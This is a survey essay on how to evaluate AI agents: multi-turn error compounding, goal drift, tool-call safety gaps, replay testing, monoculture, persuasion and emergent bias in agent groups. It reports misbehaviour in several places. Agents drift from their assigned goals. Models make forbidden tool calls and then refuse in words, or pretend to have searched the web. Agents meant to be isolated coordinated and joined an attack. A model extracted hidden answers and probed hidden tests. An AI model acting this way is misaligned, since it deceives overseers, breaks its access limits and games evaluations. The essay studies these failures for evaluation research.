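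The calculation is wrong when steps aren't independent, and the real result can be worse or better. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake, and on 20% of steps after that because it builds on the mistake. Over 100 steps it will make about eight mistakes on average, instead of one. Another model might go off course on 1% of steps but have an even chance, at each later step, of noticing and correcting the problem. It has about a 98% chance of being on course after 100 steps, compared with 37% if it could not recover. The refund agent recovers this way when it checks the first payment and finds that the money has come back.

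An evaluator who tested these two models only on histories without mistakes would score both at 99%. To tell them apart, she needs to know what they do after a mistake.

### The same task in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, May 2025) compared how models handle the same task when users describe it all at once or bit by bit. One of its 600 tasks asks how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one further fact per message. A model that has heard about the 60 snowballs and the hourly rate may answer "three hours", and that wrong answer is already in the conversation when the model learns about the melting.

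Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each task ten times in each format. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the information came in pieces over several messages, by 39% on average. When they put the same pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording the tasks did not cause the drop. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

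Two of their smaller experiments help separate the effect of scattered information from that of the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the pieces as one list and 59.1 when it received them one at a time. When a final message then restated all the facts, it scored 76.6. That message gave it the same facts as the list, but its context also included the earlier exchange, with its own premature answers. This history seems to account for the difference of about 14 points between 90.9 and 76.6.

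In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues offered another explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models misunderstand what the user intends, rather than lacking the ability to do these tasks in conversation, and they report that a method for closing this gap substantially reduces the loss. If so, the failure would lie in the interaction between user and model, which fits the relational half of the temporal and relational view. This explanation is consistent with the finding that earlier replies matter, since a model that has misread the user will leave replies based on that misreading in the conversation history.

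The effect is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the task lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o and 0.224 for the small model Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole task at once, but Luna lost the least when the task came in pieces, so the ranking on single queries did not reliably predict the ranking in conversation.

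Li and colleagues then tested the role of the model's own replies directly. They took 2,973 finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced all but the model's last reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose by only 0.027, roughly a seventh of the average loss from splitting the task. In a smaller sample, they repeated the word to keep each conversation as long as before. This made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the input.

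The average effect was small, but the edit had large effects in both directions. On pass-or-fail tasks, it turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. It improved results when models wrote tool calls but worsened them when models wrote code, perhaps because a model's earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Li and colleagues also blanked out one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one such edit improved the final score.

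Some of those improvements were probably luck. Li and colleagues had chosen conversations that went badly. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. The edited conversations also keep the user's original messages, although a real user might have written something else if the model had replied differently.

A defender of the reduction can accept all these results, because the last reply in a conversation is still the response to one long input. Li and colleagues obtained their results by writing such inputs and sending them to the model. The experiments are evidence against the assumption that scores on complete, tidy questions predict how a model will do in a conversation.

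### Mistakes in a model's own history

Conversations vary in so many ways that it is hard to tell which part of the history worsens a model's performance. In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues used a much simpler task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

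Nearly all the models did the first addition almost perfectly, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers, so the difficulty seemed to be keeping track of the total.

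The longer input might have explained the decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of mistakes and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With no mistakes in the history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length, while very large models were almost perfect. But models of every size became less accurate as the proportion of mistakes rose. A model is trained to produce a likely continuation of its input, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

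This is the clearest evidence that errors can lead to more errors. But versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the input also helped the other models, although this only works in tasks where the model doesn't need those turns.

Laban and colleagues had found that reasoning models got lost in conversation about as badly as other models. The two results are compatible. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models wrote replies about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later mistake for the user's requirements. In the adding task, an earlier mistake could only be a wrong number, which the model could work out again from the words.

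It is less certain how much this happens in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, involved something similar, such as an agent repeatedly rewording the same failed search. They acknowledge that judging whether a step in such a task is correct is often subjective.

### Drifting from a goal

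An agent's earlier actions may also affect what it is trying to do. Companies have reason to worry about this, because an agent that is no longer pursuing its original goal may do the wrong job very well, which is a different problem from making an arithmetic mistake while doing the right job.

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage an imaginary investment fund. The agent's main goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It was then supposed to sell the polluting stocks and buy cleaner ones. Arike and colleagues compared its purchases with those the same model made when emissions had been its only concern from the start. If it spent 60% of its budget on clean stocks after pursuing profits, but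 80% when emissions had been its only concern, its drift score was 0.2.

The longer an agent had pursued profits, the more it tended to drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought too few clean stocks, even after 64 rounds, but it kept slightly too many polluting ones in the hardest conditions. Most agents were worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

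Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token, so the length of the input was not the main cause. When they instead filled that phase with examples of the agent replying in meaningless strings, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

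In another experiment, two models each continued from the other's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own work. Sonnet, after taking over from GPT-4o mini, bought too few clean stocks for the first time. Testing each model on the other's history would therefore have underestimated GPT-4o mini's drift and overestimated Sonnet's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, so they are only weak evidence that it matters who created the history.

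The four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models because Sonnet already did almost perfectly on it. Their results show that a history can make an agent stray from its goal, but not how often this happens with the agents companies use in late 2026.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Some differences between a model and an agent are present from the start. In *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in writing also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tools for retrieving sensitive data such as patient records, and asked for data the rules barred them from retrieving. An automatic check recorded every forbidden tool call, including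 those the software then blocked.

All six models sometimes made the forbidden call and then refused the request in their closing message. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, in roughly 5% of runs. The proportion of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 to 57 percentage points across three differently worded sets of instructions, depending on the model. Blocking the calls reduced how much personal data leaked but did not make models attempt fewer forbidden calls.

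The refusals contradict the models' actions less than they first seem to, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message each model wrote after its last tool call. Some of these models may have fetched the records, read them and then declined to pass them on. In that case, the user would have seen a proper refusal even though the agent had already opened the patients' files.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) found a similar gap using 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, models with tools went ahead with 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. How often a model refused in chat was a poor guide to whether its tool calls were safe. The paper also examined the internal activity associated with refusal in five models, and in four of them it was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring this activity prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in most models, so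 the weakening does not fully explain the gap.

Another October 2026 paper, *Before Retrieval Begins*, reproduced the gap in models with public weights, using harmful requests that made no attempt to trick the model. It also tested whether training on written refusals would make several models more careful with tools. Three became more careful and still called tools for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. The same training made others useless in various ways, and two of them stopped calling tools even for harmless requests.

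These findings show that an evaluator can't judge an agent by the model's answers in a chat, but they provide little support for the temporal view. The gap can appear in the first action, so an evaluator could find it with a single query by describing the tools in the input and checking whether the model tries to call one. The model behaves differently because it has a different input and can produce a different kind of output, even if nothing has happened yet.

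### Replaying real histories

An evaluator could test how far a particular agent's behaviour reduces to single answers by replaying its histories as single queries. She would record a few thousand real refunds, including the exact input the model received at every step. She would then send each input to the same model several times, each in a fresh call, and compare the responses with what the agent did.

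She would need the input itself, not just a list of events. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user reports deliveries to a warehouse and then asks how many crates it holds. In one condition, the model reads the whole conversation, including its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In another, it reads only a verified record of the current stock. The events are the same in both conditions, but the model answers from different texts.

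If the model is stateless and its settings haven't changed, the replayed responses should match the agent's actions, apart from random variation. A match would confirm that single answers to the right inputs capture everything the agent does at each step. If the responses differ by more than random variation, something missing from the recorded input must have influenced the agent.

The evaluator could also test the model on histories she wrote herself. If the model made mistakes in 1% of her histories but 4% of the real ones, she would know that her histories understated the error rate by three percentage points. If the two rates were the same, she could keep using her own test, which is cheaper and doesn't require access to customers' conversations.

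However, replay can't show what happens after the model departs from the recorded run. If the recorded agent checked the first payment at step 6, but the replayed model makes a second payment instead, the bank's recorded reply no longer fits. The evaluator can count the mistake but can't see whether the model would have noticed it. To find out, she would have to let the model continue in a sandbox or simulate the bank.

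In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a form of replay to predict how new models would behave. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half.

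Their worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment as well as conversations with GPT-5.2. Whose history the model was continuing made a fairly small difference to the results. If the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Most of the large errors came from differences in how the test ran the model and its tools.

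This is some of the best evidence that behaviour over time is no more than a series of single answers. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and in ordinary chat the user writes much of the history, so the two models probably encounter similar histories. A turn, as OpenAI uses the term, can also contain many tool calls, so regenerating a turn is not always the same as asking for a single answer.

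Work that depends heavily on tools is harder to replay, because the results of tool calls depend on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues tried replaying about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, with another model simulating the tools. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool results and read access to network services. A third model compared real turns with simulated ones and mistook the simulated turn for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it did so only 11.6% of the time. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in real and simulated work when the same model did both. Replay therefore seems possible for coding agents, as long as someone has kept a very full record.

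### Memory files and learning during use

The refund agent might keep notes between tasks. On Monday it finds that the payment tool rejects cards from one bank and writes this in a file. On Tuesday it reads the file and offers a customer of that bank a transfer instead. An evaluator who replayed Tuesday's conversation without the file would see the model try the card, and might wrongly conclude that the agent had behaved unpredictably.

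The chain rule still holds when an agent has a memory file, because the file is part of the agent's environment and reading it is an observation. But the file makes the relevant history longer. Tuesday's refund depends on Monday's, so a trajectory that starts with Tuesday's customer leaves out an earlier action that affected the result. The evaluator can restore the equivalence by saving a copy of the file at every step. But to learn how often the agent will reach Tuesday with a good note, a bad one or none, she has to study Monday as well, and perhaps the months before it.

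Learning during use causes a more serious problem if it changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its responses. The formula for a trajectory requires one fixed policy, but this system's policy changes slightly after each update. The evaluator could save every version of the weights and replay each step on the right one. The formula would then hold again, but the factors in its product would describe answers from a series of models, each partly the result of what the earlier ones did.

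Her queries might also change the model. If the system learns from every conversation, sending it the same history 200 times to measure how often it skips a check could change how it responds to that history, so the last answer would come from a different policy than the first. She would have to switch off learning during the test or restore the saved weights before each query. Either would let her measure accurately how the agent behaves now, but she couldn't find out what it will do next month without watching it learn.

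## Whether deployment scale or interaction matters more

An evaluator who watched one refund agent for a month could see how it learns, but not how many people its mistakes affect, because that depends partly on how many shops use it. A widely used program that gives one answer and stops can hurt far more people than an agent that works for weeks in a single office, yet Zhang and colleagues treat deployment scale as secondary.

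Suppose a program reads each job application once and returns "interview" or "reject". It keeps no record of the applicant and gets no data on what happens to her afterwards, so it isn't an agent under any definition that requires action over time. If most employers in a country used it, its mistakes could still keep thousands of people out of work.

Nobody seems to define an agent by the number of people it reaches, although both the OECD and Zhang and colleagues give scale some role. The argument for scale is therefore better understood as a claim about which systems deserve scrutiny than as a rival definition of an agent.

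### Copies that make the same mistake

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), an algorithm may be more accurate on individual cases and still leave all its users vulnerable to failing together when conditions become unfavourable. The paper shows that monoculture carries risks even without such a shock. It also describes a common worry that an applicant whom the shared algorithm rates poorly may be rejected by every employer.

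Arithmetic shows why it matters whether employers share screening software. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and the software wrongly rejects 5% of their applications. The employers might use ten programs whose mistakes are independent, or one program that always gives the same applicant the same answer.

| | Ten independent programs | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
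| Wrongful rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful rejection | About 40,000 | 5,000 |
| People whom all ten employers wrongly reject | Almost certainly none | 5,000 |

The software makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, but with one shared program, fewer people are wrongly rejected, and those people get no interviews at all. An evaluator who only counted mistakes would miss this difference.

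Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, calls this pattern outcome homogenisation and proposes that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more of it. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large pre-trained models that companies adapt to their own purposes, because the method of adaptation mattered significantly. Two shops that build refund agents on the same model may therefore fail different customers.

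Monoculture is partly due to cost. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that few decision-makers can afford to build their own systems. It describes the result as a bottleneck, because people who repeatedly get bad decisions may lose many opportunities in life.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also finds that some considerations about people's control over their own prospects favour a single algorithm, while others favour many.

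These doubts have some merit, because the table assumes that the ten separate programs make independent mistakes, which makes sharing look worst. Ten human recruiters who all distrust gaps in a CV would also turn away the same people. And if the shared program wrongly rejected only 1% of qualified applicants, it would shut out 1,000 people instead of 5,000, which might well be fewer than the recruiters would. Judging how much harm a program does therefore requires knowing how far the alternatives' mistakes would have overlapped, as well as how many employers use it.

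### What European law counts

The EU's AI Act counts users to help classify models, not to define agents. It places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and its Annex XIII lists criteria for the European Commission to consider when identifying those models. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) quote the relevant ones in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. One is whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. Another is the number of registered end-users.

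The Commission's AI Act Service Desk advises that, besides reach, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can determine this classification, under a different point of the same annex.

Röttger and colleagues wrote their study as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They give a good argument for considering how many people use a model. A chat assistant that leans slightly against AI regulation may barely affect any one person who asks about it, but the same slant across millions of conversations could shift public debate. The model needn't be especially capable, and nobody has to misuse it. They expect risks from reach to be less severe than those from the most capable models, and don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they consider these risks to be "almost certainly materialising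 right now" because the models are already so widely used.

One proposal is for providers to report each month how many people interact directly with a given model. The measure excludes people who only receive automated decisions, because counting everyone with indirect exposure would include practically every internet user for the major models. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves out job applicants rejected by automated decisions, who are perhaps the best reason to worry about scale.

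Counting users has other limits. A retail chain that builds its refund agent on a provider's API may look like a single user to that provider, although thousands of customers write to the agent. Röttger and colleagues address this by having whoever runs the customer-facing service report its users too. However, 10,000 shops that each ask a model one question a month would still count the same as 10,000 shops that let it pay refunds, because the study sets aside where and how people use the model. A high count is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it is little help in predicting what the examination will find.

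### A million queries and two dozen agents

Suppose a million people each ask a model one question, and none of the answers affects what anyone types later. Suppose also that 24 agents work on a problem and read one another's messages. The model reaches far more people, but only the agents' responses can affect one another. People who say scale matters may mean any of three effects.

In the simplest case, harmful answers add up as deployment grows. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, a million answers will include about 10,000 harmful ones. An evaluator can estimate this total by testing one copy of the model and multiplying its rate of harmful answers by the number of answers expected in deployment.

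Answers can also go wrong together because they have a shared cause, such as an outdated rule in the training data. For n answers that each have a probability p of being harmful, with a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the total is:

Var = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

When the answers are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total for the million queries is about 100, so the total will almost certainly fall between 9,500 and 10,500. If ρ is only 0.01, the expected total is the same, but the standard deviation rises to nearly 10,000, and a total of 20,000 would no longer be surprising. A shared cause whose effect is too weak to notice in any pair of answers can therefore account for most of the risk across a million of them.

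The third effect is feedback, in which one response influences the inputs behind later ones. It is easy to confuse with a shared cause, since both make mistakes cluster, but correcting one response can change later ones only if there is feedback. Correcting one message among the 24 agents could change everything they wrote afterwards, while correcting one of the million answers would leave the others as they were, even if they had gone wrong for the same reason.

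This gives defenders of the temporal and relational view their best reply. An evaluator can learn about the million queries by testing one copy on enough well-chosen inputs, however many people use it. To learn about the 24 agents, she also has to find out which inputs they create for one another. That requires a different kind of test, whereas scale mostly requires doing the same test more carefully. But this is no reason to think the 24 agents are more dangerous than a screening program that half the employers in a country use.

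Queries are also rarely as separate as in this example. If a million people ask which kettle to buy and the model keeps naming one brand, that brand will collect more reviews, and the model may later read those reviews when it answers somebody else. An applicant whom every lender rejects may miss a payment, which will make her next application look worse. In such cases, earlier answers influence later ones by changing the world outside the model. This is more likely when many people use the same system, so scale can itself cause interaction.

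### Conversation compared with a single message

Persuasion research allows a fairly direct comparison between a single response and a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, in which the model tried to persuade them. Others instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Hackenburg and colleagues measured each effect against a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

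Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 percentage points further than the message did, making it 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. The earlier experiments on belief in conspiracy theories had also suggested that such changes can last. But lasting effects alone aren't evidence that interaction matters, since a good leaflet might also have them.

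The back-and-forth may not have caused the difference. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the model had time to say much more than 200 words. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight persuasion strategies and found that strategies that led models to make more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. This suggests that conversation may persuade people largely because it delivers more material, and less because the model adapts to the individual.

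One could test this by showing each participant the model's side of somebody else's conversation on the same issue. The text would match a live conversation in length and number of claims, but none of it would be written in response to the reader. If live conversation still persuaded people more, responsiveness would be the likely reason.

The results also give some support to the case for scale. Going by the reported percentages, the static messages moved opinion by about seven points and the conversations by about ten. A message that reached one and a half times as many people would shift opinion by roughly as much in total, if it worked equally well on all of them. A campaign could easily send a message to a hundred times as many people as would complete a nine-minute conversation.

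### Groups with preferences their members lack

Interaction can also produce a result that you couldn't predict by multiplying one agent's behaviour by the number of agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of agents play a naming game. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see what had happened in its last five interactions. The instructions didn't mention a group, so an agent had a reason to match its current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

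Most of the groups had 24 members, all running on the same model, and chose from ten letters. With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. Groups of up to 200 also did. Over many runs, some letters won much more often than others, whereas equally attractive letters should each have won about equally often.

Ashery and colleagues then reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, to find out where the preference came from. They asked agents with empty memories to choose thousands of times and found no statistically significant preference in any of the models, yet the groups favoured one letter.

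The researchers traced how this happened in Llama 3.1. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The first two figures don't differ significantly from half. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a failure, but they didn't treat the two letters alike when their experience was mixed. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents with more experience thus leaned towards M, which made M more likely to match, and each match made both partners more likely to play it again.

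"No bias alone" therefore means no bias with an empty memory. The lopsided preference was already present in how the model responded to certain histories, and an evaluator could have found it by sending those histories as single queries, if she had known which ones to send. The obvious test of whether the model prefers M to Q, checking its first choice, would not have revealed the preference.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised the game. Their training data probably includes research on such games, so they could be reproducing a known result instead of developing a convention. Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and said that it is best to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many,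 predicted that the whole group would converge.

This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the agents invented conventions spontaneously. It does much less to explain the collective bias, because nothing in the theory of coordination games favours M over Q. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) makes a similar point, noting that the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model. The objection concerns where each agent's way of playing came from, but whatever the source, the group's preference appeared only after the agents began responding to one another.

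Interaction also changes how much damage a few faulty copies can do. If a corrupted copy of a model answers 2% of a million separate queries, 2% of the answers are suspect. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had already settled on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 67% in one case to 2% in another, which was a single agent in a group of 48.

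In the naming game, agents earn points for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed that incentive. Each of 50 agents supported one of two opinions. At every step, the software picked one agent, showed it what all the others supported, and asked for its own view. The agents had no memory. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second opinion to 1 when everyone supports the first. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula for the probability that an agent picks the first opinion:

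P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β is the agent's tendency to follow the majority, and h is its own leaning. An agent with β = 2 and h = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, picks the first opinion about 60% of the time when the others are evenly divided. When 45 of the 50 agents support the second opinion, m is −0.8, and the agent picks the first only about 6% of the time. A group of such agents that starts out evenly divided will drift towards the first opinion, but one that starts with 45 supporters of the second will tend to stay with the second, even though every member leans towards the first.

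De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment. The term is a little strong, because it means only that a group has settled on the opposite of the position it would have reached from an even start, whether or not that position was right. The effect depends on the model and the topic. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewables, whatever their starting opinions. By the formula, groups could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

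Past events can also keep affecting a group of agents when none of its members remembers them. On one topic, De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed those 35. The original 50 kept their new opinion. Their weights hadn't changed and they had no memory, so the effect remained only in what they were telling one another, and an evaluator who then tested them one at a time would have found no difference.

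Agents have also coordinated outside laboratory games. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate in July 2026, and that about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

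### How interaction depends on numbers

Most studies of this kind compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size, so they can't show how group size matters. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had groups of two to many thousands of agents play the naming game with pairs of words. Because running a language model for every move would have been impractical, they recorded how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible memory, of which there are 1,365 when an agent remembers five interactions. Simulated agents then chose words using those probabilities. The simulations closely matched games played by the models themselves.

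This procedure supports the argument that behaviour over time reduces to single answers, since the recorded answers were enough to reproduce what the groups did. But Flint and colleagues could not tell from the answers alone which word would win. They had to let the agents interact, or solve equations that describe their interaction. For the pair "her" and "his", all four models had nearly the same individual tendencies, yet groups running on two of them settled on "her" and groups running on the other two on "his".

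Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck in the first few rounds can win before the agents' shared tendencies have much effect. In a larger group, luck tends to average out, and the word the interaction favours wins more often. Above a certain size, that word wins every time, if the group reaches agreement at all. This size varied from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

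Group size could even reverse the result. When the words were "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more came to favour "gay". A developer who tested one agent, or a group of four, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a group of 24.

The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, and choosing between two words is very different from handling refunds. Still, the results make it hard to rank interaction above scale, because the effect of interaction depended on how many agents took part. They don't quite show that scale matters more either, because deployment scale usually means the number of running copies or users, whereas the number that mattered here was how many agents could influence one another.

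An experiment could separate scale from interaction by keeping the number of agents fixed and changing only how they are connected. Suppose a researcher runs 6,000 copies of the same model. In one condition, every copy works alone. In others, she divides them into 3,000 pairs, 1,000 groups of six or 250 groups of 24, or puts all 6,000 in one group. She gives every connected agent the same number of exchanges, so that those in larger groups don't get more practice.

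She would need two further conditions to isolate feedback. In one, each agent would read messages recorded from a different group, so it would see similar material but couldn't influence later messages. If the bias still appeared, reading such messages would be enough to produce it. In the other, she would mix several models in each group. If the bias shrank, it would be partly due to a shared cause.

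Flint and colleagues' results suggest that when 6,000 copies of Llama choose between the words "straight" and "gay", the outcome would depend on the size of the groups they interact in, not only on the total number of copies or whether they interact. The 3,000 pairs should mostly settle on "straight" and the 1,000 groups of six on "gay", although a regulator counting copies would record 6,000 in both cases.

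## Testing how an agent acts as well as what it achieves

A success rate may not show how an agent behaves, just as a count of copies may not show how a group of agents behaves. Suppose two agents handle refunds for a shop, and each satisfies 90% of its customers. One asks what is wrong with the product and checks the refund rules, while the other immediately refunds everyone who complains. The shop's owner would want to know which one she had bought, but she couldn't find out from the satisfaction ratings.

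In *Position*, Cherep and colleagues use a similar pair of customer service agents to argue that agents need a different kind of test from most AI systems. Evaluators compare the output of a static system, such as a spam filter or a credit-risk model, with the correct answer, and a person usually decides what to do with that output. Cherep and colleagues call systems that make sequences of decisions, such as the refund agent, "behavioural". They argue that nobody can fully predict such a system's behaviour from its design, so evaluators have to watch it, vary its circumstances and interpret what it does.

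They borrow the term equifinality from the behavioural sciences to describe different conduct leading to the same result. One negotiator may win a discount by persuasion and another by threats. In their programming example, an agent has to fix a bug and is judged on whether the new code passes all the tests provided. One agent writes special cases for the inputs that failed, while another identifies the kind of bug and repairs the algorithm.

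Suppose the bug makes the shop's code miscalculate, in leap years, the last day a customer can return a kettle. If the tests cover three dates, the patching agent can add three lines that return the right answers for them, while the repairing agent corrects the leap-year rule. Both versions pass, but the patched code will still fail on leap-year dates that weren't tested.

Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that this difference also shows in the finished code, so a careful reviewer could spot it without seeing how the agent worked. A case from June 2026 is harder to catch by reviewing the finished code. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task. In another task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. An answer copied from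 hidden code can be identical to one the model worked out honestly, in which case only the record of its actions shows the difference.

### When two agents get the same score

Cherep and colleagues express the problem formally. Let π₁ be the policy of the patching agent and π₂ the policy of the repairing agent. A metric M gives each policy a score, and φ is the property that the evaluator cares about, in this case whether the agent repairs the whole class of bugs. M fails to identify φ if there are two policies for which:

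M(π₁) = M(π₂), but φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂)

Both agents pass every test, so their scores are equal, but only one has the property. A single pair like this proves that nobody can reliably infer φ from M. The score may still be useful evidence, since agents that pass may be more likely to have made a proper repair than agents that fail.

A behavioural test is a further function, B, which the evaluator computes from the agents' trajectories. It must satisfy:

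φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) ⇒ B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

The test must give different results for any two policies that differ in the property, even if their scores are the same. For the programming agents, Cherep and colleagues suggest measuring the size of each edit, the complexity of its control structure or how abstract it is. For the customer service agents, an evaluator could vary the difficulty of the complaint and count the exchanges. An agent that handles every complaint the same way is probably following a script.

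The condition rules out giving two different kinds of agent the same result, but it allows B to differ between agents that are alike in every way that matters. A "test" that stored each agent's complete record would meet the condition, provided that the property left some trace there, but the evaluator would learn nothing from it. A useful test must also be unaffected by irrelevant differences, such as the names an agent gives to its variables.

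B can also detect only behaviour that appears in the trajectories the evaluator collects. If two refund agents differ only when a customer's card is closed, she has to include that case in her tests to see the difference.

Research on simulated robots, which Cherep and colleagues discuss as a precedent, shows that benchmark scores don't always reveal how a system acts. One study compared learned walking controllers with a simple oscillator that repeats a rhythm and ignores its sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned controllers got much worse and the oscillator kept working. The benchmark scores hadn't shown which systems used feedback, even though using feedback is what distinguishes an agent in the temporal view.

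### What shopping agents respond to

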